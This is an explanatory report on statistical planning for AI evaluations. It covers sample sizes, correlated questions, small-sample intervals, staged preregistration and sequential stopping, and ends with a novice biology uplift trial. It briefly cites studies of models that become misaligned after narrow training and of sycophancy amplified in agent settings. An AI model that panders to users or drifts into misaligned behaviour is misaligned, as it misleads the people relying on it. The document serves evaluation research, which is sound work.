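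The same arithmetic applies to public safety benchmarks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security company APIsec, examined eight test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so finding no harmful answers on one of them would exclude a harm rate of 1%. But a model that gave harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would still give none on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time.

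Comparing two models that rarely fail takes far more data. To show that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model in an unpaired test, but Kaur's largest suite has only 2,100.

These figures assume that the team detects every failure and never flags a good answer. If an AI judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers, a flawless model has only a 22% chance of getting through 74 runs without a flag. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for such errors by comparing the judge's failure count with an adjusted threshold. If the judge also catches 90% of real failures, a true failure rate of 4% becomes a flagged rate of about 5.5% (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02), so the team would test against 5.5%. The team would have to estimate the judge's two error rates from human-checked answers, and the uncertainty in those estimates increases the sample it needs.

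### What counts as one observation?

All of these sample sizes refer to independent observations, and a large spreadsheet of results may contain surprisingly few of them.

Related questions are the most common problem. If ten questions concern the same document, a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

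Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the paired study needs about 3,300 questions instead of 1,740. With 25 questions per document, the design effect is 3.4 and the study needs about 5,900 questions. In a paired comparison, ρ is the within-group correlation between the differences in the two models' scores, which may be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves.

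Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Its 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Even a tiny correlation within groups of questions matters when the groups are very large. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. For one pair of models with a gap of 6.6 points, Kotawala found a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but this produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This correction is right if the 14 subjects stand in for all the others a user might ask about, but unnecessary for someone who cares only about those 14.

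Repeated runs of the same question are related too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that start to misbehave after narrow training, one set of 670 judged answers came from only 52 prompts, and the study's rule is to count prompts as observations. If a model always behaved the same way when the help-line team repeated a prompt, 15 prompts run about five times each would be 15 observations, not 74. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above 18%.

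Repeats are still useful when answers vary, and Miller's formula for a paired comparison shows how useful:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) ÷ δ²

The first term, ω², measures how much the true difference between models A and B varies from question to question. The other two measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, divided by K, the number of answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. By the same formula, no number of repeats could lower it below 6.6 points with only 198 questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

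*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a team interested only in a fixed list of questions can ignore the variation between them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a registration should state which one the team will estimate.

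Repeating each task also shows whether an AI agent fails the same tasks every time, which its average accuracy does not. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who ran every task five times, notes that of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks each time.

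A published figure can be hard to use if it is unclear what was counted. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts for Claude 2, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the share of prompts with a harmful answer but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur also argues that when an expert tries a hundred attacks, each based on the last, they count together as one observation.

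If the claim is about models in general, each model is one observation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models pander to users more when they run as agents. With 1,200 observations in each condition, it had more than 99% power to detect the average difference it found. But its correlation across models rested on only six observations, and the estimate was −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70. Detecting even a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and more answers from the same six would not have helped. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few models describe those models rather than generalise to others. The same caution applies to generalising from ten tasks, even if an agent has attempted each one a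 hundred times.

### When the usual formulas fail

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal, bell-shaped curve. Averages of many independent observations follow this curve closely, by the central limit theorem, but averages on very small benchmarks, such as a set of 15 competition math problems, may not.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations in which they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

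The problem is most obvious when a model makes no mistakes. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed failure rate is zero, so the interval for 74 clean runs would go from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single model. The Wilson interval, which accounts for how uncertainty varies with the true rate, has an upper limit of 4.9% here. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely has an upper limit of 4.8%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval also gives 4.9%, but it is often wider than necessary.

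All three limits are above the company's 4% threshold, although 74 clean runs were supposed to rule out a rate that high. This is because the intervals are two-sided and leave 2.5% of the error on each side, while the 74-run rule puts the whole 5% on one side. The one-sided exact limit is just under 4%. A team that registers only "a 95% interval" could therefore decide whether it passes after seeing the results, by choosing a one-sided or two-sided interval.

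Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for related questions and for comparisons between models. These methods had the best coverage in their simulations, but the simulations favored them by drawing the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. In further simulations with other distributions, Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the usual intervals. Miller relied on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands.

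A team planning a small study can choose its sample size with a simulation instead of a formula. The team generates thousands of artificial data sets containing the smallest effect that matters, runs the registered test on each, and repeats this with larger samples until 80% of the results are significant. The simulation can also account for related questions or errors by the judge.

Keller and colleagues instead use generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are assumed to follow a bell curve. They applied such models to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks and got more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simple averages gave. The gain depends on extra assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data.

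This method also shows whether a team should add more questions or more repeats of the same questions. In NIST's summary of the report, AI systems averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions in the table group, so new questions would reduce the uncertainty most. In the fallacy group, the systems were less consistent on the same question, so repeats would help more.

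Many evaluators may still be using standard errors that are much too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. A team that planned with the reported figures would need roughly three to six times as many observations, assuming that more data would average out the missing noise. More questions would not remove noise that came from the choice of judge or prompt.

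### Nine runs or 5,400 predictions?

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether language models forecast better when they bet play money. Three models predicted whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Each forecaster did three runs with betting and three without, giving nine runs per condition, with 600 predictions in each run.

Todasco preregistered the hypothesis that betting would help. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, and comparing the averages of the runs gave a p-value of 0.089. The paper calls the study a pilot and reports that the gain was not significant.

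Predictions within a run come from the same model in the same session, so the 5,400 predictions in each condition are not independent tests of betting. Treating them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.002, which could have led a less careful researcher to a firm conclusion. Even counting the nine runs instead is generous if the conclusion is meant to cover models in general, because only three models made the forecasts.

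With nine runs per condition, a difference has to reach about one standard deviation to be significant. If the true effect were half that size, the study would detect it only about 17% of the time, and any significant estimate would be at least double the true effect. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power would take 64 runs per condition. Todasco's one significant finding was that accuracy improved faster over the rounds with betting (p = 0.011). But the estimated effect was 1.35 standard deviations, and Todasco rightly treated it as a rough estimate for later work to check.

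Pilots are good at exposing practical faults. In Todasco's pilot, one of the three planned forecasters repeatedly stalled in the betting condition and had to be replaced by another model. Pilots are much less useful for planning the size of the next study. Todasco's interval for the effect of betting on accuracy ran from −0.20 to 1.90 standard deviations, which is compatible with slight harm or a very large benefit. The next team should choose δ based on the decision it faces and use the pilot only to estimate the variance.

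The variance estimate is also uncertain with only a few runs. After nine runs, its 95% confidence interval extends to 3.7 times the estimate, and the required sample size is proportional to the variance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small pilot can understate the variance and advises adding a margin. One option is to plan with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. After nine runs, this makes the sample about 75% larger.

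### When the affordable sample is too small

A team with a fixed budget can use the same formula to calculate the smallest difference it could reliably detect. With 400 shared questions and 20% disagreement, that is about 6 points. The study is worth running if no smaller difference would change the decision. If a 3-point difference would matter, the team has to get more information from the same budget or set a less ambitious goal.

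Pairing and repeated answers may be enough. The team could also use a one-sided test, which reduces the paired sample from 1,740 to about 1,370 questions. This is reasonable if the team registers the choice and the company would keep the older model whether the newer one was equal or worse.

A team can also ask one broad question instead of many narrow ones. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects AI judges, has 24 usable comparisons for judging relevance, and 13 of them were too small to detect an effect of the size they showed. Its confirmatory claims therefore rest on pooled results. Pooling gives an average, so a team that needs to know about one particular judge still has too little data.

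If the sample is still too small, the team can register the study as a pilot and report estimates with intervals. It should also report the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, so that readers don't mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot on how different models use stored memories, found a non-significant difference of 0.009 on its main score with 172 observations. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or larger. The paper therefore treats the result as inconclusive and estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 15 times as much data.

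When failures are very rare, a larger benchmark may never be affordable, but a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can help. Kaur describes an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Getting that much evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the harm rates being compared were one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Evaluators would have to measure both success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and few developers report such figures.

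The team can also decide not to run the study, since a test too weak to change the decision about the safeguard would only cost money.

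## What is gained by registering a study in waves?

A team often can't calculate the sample size it needs until it has collected some data, because the formula requires a baseline rate and a variance. It can get these by working in waves. A wave is a round of data collection with its own dated registration, filed before the round begins. There are usually three waves.

| Wave | Purpose | What the team may change afterwards | What it has to keep |
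|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Learn baseline rates and find faults in the prompts, scoring and software | Almost anything, including the hypothesis | The smallest effect that matters, and a record of everything it tried |
| Confirmatory wave | Test the registered prediction on fresh data | The questions for the next wave | The primary outcome, prediction, scoring, exclusions, test and stopping rule |
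| Replication | Find out whether the result holds for new models or new items | The questions for any further wave | Everything except the new models or items that its registration names |

A pilot's registration can be a few lines long, since a pilot doesn't test a prediction. The team has to keep the pilot data out of the confirmatory analysis, because it may have adjusted its prompts to fit them. A replication should preferably change only one thing. If the help-line team introduces new prompts and a new model together and the effect disappears, it won't know which change was responsible.

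A replication also can't expose a fault that both waves share. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe an improvement in a small model's scores that appeared again on a second set of questions. An audit later found that in both rounds the software had been sending the model the correct answer with each question. Xu and Chen then planted known faults in a working set-up, one at a time, and repeated each faulty measurement on new questions. In 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, the repeat showed nearly the same distortion, although in 7 of those 9 the design largely determined its size. A replication is therefore more convincing if somebody else writes the software.

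### What a pilot can and can't tell you

A pilot can find faults before anyone runs a model. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, are building a test of whether language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups alike. They checked a first set of 58 items, in 25 item groups, against a list of requirements. One author found faults in 24 of the item groups and the other, working independently, in 21. Three prompts asked the model for balanced or equal treatment, which was the behavior the test was meant to observe. Five sets of items that should have had Iraqi-dialect versions contained only placeholders.

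Pilots are also good for estimating baseline rates. Suppose the help-line team rewrites its prompts to resemble real conversations more closely. It wants to detect a 3-point fall in unsafe advice, the smallest that would make the company switch models. If the older model's rate is still 20%, the team needs about 2,600 prompts per model. In the pilot, however, the older model gives unsafe advice in reply to only 30 of 300 new prompts, or 10%. The formula for 80% power then gives:

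n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

The second wave can be about half as large as planned, because rates nearer zero vary less from sample to sample. The pilot's 95% interval for the baseline is about 7% to 14%, so a cautious team would plan for 14% and use about 1,900 prompts per model.

Before the pilot, the team has to decide whether its target is a fall of 3 points at any baseline or 15% fewer failures. The two are the same at a baseline of 20%, where both mean a fall to 17%. If the pilot finds a baseline of 10%, 15% fewer failures means a fall of 1.5 points, to 8.5%, and the second wave would need about 5,850 prompts per model. A team that decided after the pilot could pick the target that gave the sample size it preferred.

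The pilot's effect size should not determine the sample size. Suppose the team also runs the newer model on 300 prompts and 15 of its answers, or 5%, are unsafe. To detect the 5-point difference seen in the pilot, the team would need only about 430 prompts per model. But the pilot's interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 9 points, and if the true difference is 3 points, a study of that size would detect it only about 35% of the time. Teams are also more likely to continue after a promising pilot, so the pilot effects used for planning are, on average, larger than the true effects.

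### Checking the results before the end

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for ending data collection. The simplest rule is to stop at the planned sample size. Suppose the help-line team instead runs its 1,350 prompts in five batches of 270, tests all the data so far after each batch, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the models don't differ, the team will announce a difference about 14% of the time.

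That is less than the 23% for five independent tests, because each test reuses the earlier data. The rate still rises with more looks. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives 37% for 100 looks and 53% for 1,000. An evaluator whose software updates the p-value after every answer can easily look that often.

In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a correction that applies the same stricter limit at every look. With five equally spaced looks, the limit is about 0.016, as Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner explain in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (2023). A p-value of 0.03 would therefore not stop the help-line study after the second batch, nor would it be significant after the fifth, although it would have been if the team had looked only once.

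Extra looks require a larger maximum sample, but the study often stops sooner. In one design from *Sequential Analysis*, with two looks and 90% power, the maximum is 10% larger than in a study with a single test. If the effect is as large as planned, the study stops halfway 59% of the time and uses 22% less data on average than the single-test study. Other corrections distribute the risk of a false positive differently across the looks. The O'Brien–Fleming limits are very strict at first and end at about 0.04, so a team that reaches the last look faces a threshold only slightly stricter than the usual 0.05.

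Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a stroke treatment whose investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and check the results after 25%, 50% and 75% of them. At the first check, with 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the stopping limit of 0.0125, and the investigators stopped enrolling. Studies that stop early because of a good result tend to exaggerate the effect, since they are most likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. Stopping because a good result looks very unlikely does not add false positives, but it lowers power.

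Pocock's correction requires the team to fix the number of looks. Other methods remain valid whenever the team stops, and one way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that the models are equally safe:

1. The team gives both models the same prompts and keeps only the cases in which exactly one of them gives unsafe advice. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the unsafe one.
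2. The team starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.2 when the older model is the unsafe one and by 0.8 when the newer model is.
3. If the models are equally safe, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The team can therefore check the score after every prompt, stop if it reaches 20, and report at the 5% significance level that the newer model is safer. If the older model is the unsafe one in 60% of the prompts where only one model responds unsafely, the score takes about 150 such prompts on average to reach 20.

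Abraham Wald developed a related test during the Second World War, when manufacturers used it for quality control. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that this test may never reach a decision if the truth lies between the two hypotheses it compares. A team using it should therefore also register a maximum sample size. For tests with no planned end, *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proposes a different method, which counts a result only if it is significant repeatedly.

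Separate waves need their own rule for what counts as success. If a team runs two waves on fresh data and claims success when either is significant, its chance of a false positive is 9.75%. If it requires both to be significant, the chance is 0.25%, but power falls from 80% to 64%, as it does with two primary outcomes.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Fresh data are hard to guarantee when anyone can rerun a released model in seconds. Thomas and colleagues solve this by registering a study before the model used for its confirmatory analysis exists. The researcher develops the set-up on current models, then registers it in full with rules for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis uses the first eligible model released after registration.

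The eligibility rules must be precise enough for an outsider to apply them to any new release. They might name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. They should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family.

To test the procedure, Thomas and colleagues acted as a dishonest researcher would. They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models, using the two tasks with known answers: the human-written peer reviews from 2020 and the food diaries in which the later day has fewer calories about half the time. They counted a set-up as a p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of its valid answers. They then checked whether the same set-up reached that threshold on the next model released. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

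They also followed the procedure themselves. They tested 14 models, registered the study on 25 March 2026, and used Grok 4.20, released six days later, as the confirmatory model. Of the seven p-hacks that had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. The registration didn't list GPT 5.4 as a pilot model, but using it didn't inflate the failure rate, since all five p-hacks that had worked on GPT 5.3 failed on Grok 4.20.

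A researcher could try to p-hack the procedure by registering the set-up with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. These strategies still failed at least 60% of the time. They failed at least 50% of the time when only one company's models were eligible, though some of those comparisons involve very few cases.

Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day truly had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected this effect about as often as the same model did when the test was repeated.

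The main drawback is the wait for the next eligible model, which would have averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3, for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one set-up that reached the threshold, and a researcher who was free to search would have found it.

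### How many of these p-hacks would have vanished anyway?

Much of the diary result could be chance. If a set-up has no effect and each of 100 answers is like a coin toss, the later day will still come up at least 53 times in about 31% of studies. If the next model's answers are another 100 coin tosses, about 69% of the apparent p-hacks will vanish on that model. The observed figure was 73%. In the registered test, five of the six diary p-hacks vanished, and chance alone would make at least five vanish about 40% of the time.

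This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that one model's errors are unrelated to another's. Neither is quite true, because every model judged the same 100 pairs. The later day had fewer calories in 49 of them, so a model that judged perfectly would score 49 and never reach 53. Accurate models should therefore produce fewer lucky results than coin tosses, but models that misjudge the same pairs would tend to repeat each other's results.

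The full results allow a check that doesn't need these assumptions. Set-ups that reached 53% on one model reached it again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), while those that fell short reached it on the next in 31 of 129 (24%). Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next. Two set-ups use the same prompt at temperature 0 and differ only in a sampling setting that should hardly matter at that temperature, yet p-hacks carried over in none of five cases with one and in five of seven with the other.

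Thomas and colleagues address part of this problem. They note that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and say they chose 53% as a "more sensitive" threshold. Only two of the 44 apparent p-hacks reached 59%. They compared their results with a repeat on the same model only for diaries with a real effect added. The same comparison on diaries without an added effect would show how many p-hacks disappear when only the sample of diaries changes.

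The procedure is still useful if most of these p-hacks were luck, because a lucky result should fail on fresh data. But the diary task can't show that the fresh data had to come from a new model, since 100 new pairs of diaries might have worked just as well.

The peer-review task is better evidence for using a new model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on batched reviews look like a real weakness of the model, so they would probably have recurred on new reviews, but the next model made none. P-hacks carried over to the next model in 26% of cases, while set-ups that had fallen short reached the threshold on the next model in 10% (16 of 163). So at least some of the p-hacks were more than luck, but most still failed on the next model. The effective sample is smaller than 23, however, because 11 of the p-hacks came from three very similar batched set-ups.

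### A fairness test that runs twice

Alseelawi and Aljumaily registered their Iraqi fairness test on 29 October 2026, before running any model. They plan to give ten to twelve models pairs of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned or only in the variety of Arabic used, standard or Iraqi dialect. One of their four predictions is that models will refuse requests in Iraqi dialect more often than the same requests in standard Arabic.

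Each model will go through the complete test twice. A prediction counts as supported for a model only if the result is significant in both runs, after a correction for multiple tests. If only one run is significant, the result will be reported as "not replicated".

Both runs use the same questions, so the second gives less protection than a wave on fresh data would. It can reveal random variation in the model's answers, but not whether the questions happen to be unrepresentative.

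A power calculation had already led the authors to raise the number of pairs of prompts about different groups from 30 to 50. With 30 pairs, they expected a model to refuse exactly one of the two prompts in about nine pairs, so they could have detected a bias only if about 91% of those refusals fell on the same side. With 50 pairs, the figure is about 84%, so the test will still detect only a strong bias.

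The measure comparing the depth and tone of two answers isn't ready, because it requires a scoring guide and two trained raters, and the authors have neither. They will collect and store the answers, then register the guide in a dated amendment before anyone scores them. This plan is more honest than registering an undefined measure, but weaker than registering the guide before the data exist, because the authors could read the stored answers while writing it. They could avoid this problem by having someone else write the guide, or by collecting those answers after the amendment.

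### Following up an unplanned result

Xu and Chen ran four registered studies between September and November 2026, and used the third to test a pattern they had noticed in the second. All four studies compared ways of prompting a model with fixed weights. Xu and Chen split each benchmark into search, replication and test questions. They used an automated tool to look for better prompts on the search questions only, and locked the chosen prompts before running any model on the test questions.

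In the second study, Xu and Chen gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions about ageing and survival. Without an added prompt it got 20% right, partly because the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. Two prompts found by the tool raised this to about 54%. But always guessing the most common answer would also have scored 54%, and on questions about survival the model now answered "yes" at least 94% of the time. They had not set out to test this pattern, so they reported it as descriptive. On 26 October they registered a third study to test whether it would recur with two smaller models and other benchmarks.

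Comparing a prompt with constant guessing is informative only if the model without the prompt doesn't already beat guessing. Xu and Chen made that condition a premise of the confirmatory test and checked it on 200 search questions per benchmark before completing the registration.

| Benchmark | Correct answers without an added prompt (two models) | Constant guessing | Status of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
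| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 160 and 151 | 123 | "Premise not met", so descriptive only |
| Financial PhraseBank, the tone of financial news | 111 and 127 | 132 | Confirmatory |

The pattern did not recur on Financial PhraseBank, where all four prompts found by the tool beat constant guessing by 14 to 20 points. It seemed to recur on Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, where the prompts scored within one point of constant guessing on the test questions and the models answered "no" more than 90% of the time. But Autocast had 977 test questions, 23 short of the minimum that Xu and Chen had set, so they had declared it exploratory before running any model on it. They kept to that decision, even though it meant that the result most like the original pattern could not count as confirmation. The third study also changed the models and the tasks together, so we can't tell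 from it why the pattern appeared in some cases and not others.

In the fourth study, Xu and Chen tested one possible cause, that the tool had searched on questions with too many identical answers. After a pilot of 12 searches showed how much results varied between searches, they settled on five per condition. The pilot also led them to add a comparison, although their own rules said that the pilot should not change the hypotheses, and they disclosed this. When 80% of the search questions shared an answer, the resulting prompts made models worse at recognising the rarer answer in all four cases, though in one of them the interval included zero.

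None of this counts as confirmatory, because Xu and Chen didn't keep their promise to save a list of digital fingerprints of the prompts to their public record before the replication stage. Under their rule, any deviation makes every result descriptive. They applied it after an independent review, when they already knew the results, and five claims that had met the registered criteria lost their confirmatory status. The rule kept them from excusing their own deviation, but it treats a missing file as seriously as a changed outcome.

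### Does registration discourage unplanned discovery?

Registering a study in waves lets researchers use the next wave to test whatever they found in the last. This helps answer critics who worry that researchers who register a plan will stop looking for anything outside it, or will dismiss a surprise because they didn't predict it. It is a stronger reply than the usual one, which is that researchers may still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory, as Vaccaro's template requires.

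Several teams have registered studies in waves. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of whether reminders help a small coding agent, found two patterns in results from one computing platform. The team wrote them down in code as directional hypotheses before reading the relevant results from a second platform, then tested them there. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) registered three preliminary tests, and the team wrote down in advance what it would do if each failed. All three failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

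Each wave uses up fresh data, however. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, the software kept each data set sealed until the matching registration was in place and unaltered. The team opened each set once and didn't use it again. *Before the Choice* (2026) faced the same limit after a registered test failed. Either the model lacked the information the team was looking for, or the team's instrument couldn't read it. The paper treated this as a new question, because the sealed test data had already been used and couldn't serve to retest the original hypothesis.

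A follow-up can also be too small to be conclusive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied what happens when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as grader, and registered each stage separately. One replication had only 33 items, and its estimate was −0.08 with an interval from −0.49 to +0.33. That result neither confirms the earlier one nor rules out a sizeable effect.

The objection is therefore strongest for teams that can afford only one round. If the help-line team used half of its 1,350 prompts to explore and half to test what it found, its power to detect a 3-point difference would fall from 80% to about 51%. It could use all the prompts on the registered question and report any unexpected result as exploratory, but then someone else would have to pay for the next wave. If the provider had withdrawn the model by then, nobody could test that result on the same model.

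## What happened when a large biology trial fixed its main number in advance?

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Models were already beating experts on written tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But such tests don't show whether a beginner who consults a model will succeed in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported no significant difference on the trial's registered primary outcome. The researchers had planned for far more successes than occurred, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

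### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks. The 77 in the model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve in each of five tasks but not how.

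The study's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The primary outcome was the share of people who completed all three. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, this was because a person who fails at any one of them can't make a virus from scratch. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, but the researchers kept them in the main analysis, following the treatment-policy strategy.

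Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers that NIST publishes at fixed times. The registration named the times in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split.

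Hong and colleagues registered the design on AsPredicted before participants started work. They registered the full statistical plan after the trial had begun, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used the models.

### Why 75 people per group looked like enough

To set the sample size, the researchers estimated success rates for each core task from pilot simulations. They also assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would tend to succeed at producing the virus. For the tasks combined, they expected success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group.

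They chose a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, which changes the multiplier in the sample-size formula to (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.57:

n = 8.57 × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance limit, gives 75 people per group, which matches the paper. The trial reached that number, but the success rates were much lower than expected.

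| Core task | Assumed (internet, models) | Observed (internet, models) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues' estimate of success at growing cells without a model was almost exactly right, though they write that success at this task was much higher than anticipated. For the other two tasks, they had expected more than three times as many successes in the internet group as there were. They had also expected the models to help most with assembling DNA, the one core task at which the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

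The low baseline rate removed most of the trial's power. If the models doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, a gain of less than 6 percentage points. The researchers had planned for a gain of nearly 22. The required sample size is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gain. At these lower rates, the variance is less than half as large as planned, but the squared gain is only a fourteenth as large, so the trial would need about six times as many people, or roughly 440 per group.

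Hong and colleagues estimated that their group sizes gave them 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. The 36% figure is probably too high, because the test they finally used was stricter, and its power to detect a doubling would be closer to 25%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

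A larger pilot could have revealed the problem. If 50 beginners had tried the tasks with only the internet and three had succeeded, the 95% interval for the baseline would have run from about 2% to 16%, which excludes the assumed 18.8%. But running that pilot for the full eight weeks would have meant a study a third the size of the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest either using larger pilots or giving participants more time to finish.

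### The registered result

Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the model group. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the model group would still have had at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut beginners' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. The interval includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the researchers had assumed in their power calculation, so the trial can't rule out a relative benefit of that size.

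The same result is much more informative in percentage points. The model group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Even the top of that interval is well below the assumed gain of 21.6 points. This is fairly clear evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks, but the trial doesn't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success.

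### The more favourable results

If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could truthfully have reported that language models significantly improve beginners' laboratory skills. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Because the registration named completion of all three tasks as the primary outcome, readers can see that growing cells was one of four secondary outcomes.

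With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither p-value meets. The result for regular attenders is also weaker because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group. Almost equal numbers fell short in each group (12 and 13), but the kinds of people who did may have differed between groups.

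The model group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). The researchers had planned this analysis but classed it as exploratory, and it uses the same successes as the other comparison, so it adds less support than a separate experiment would. The claim in the paper's discussion that access to models "did improve cell culture performance" is too strong. A benefit on this task is likely and worth testing as the primary outcome of another trial.

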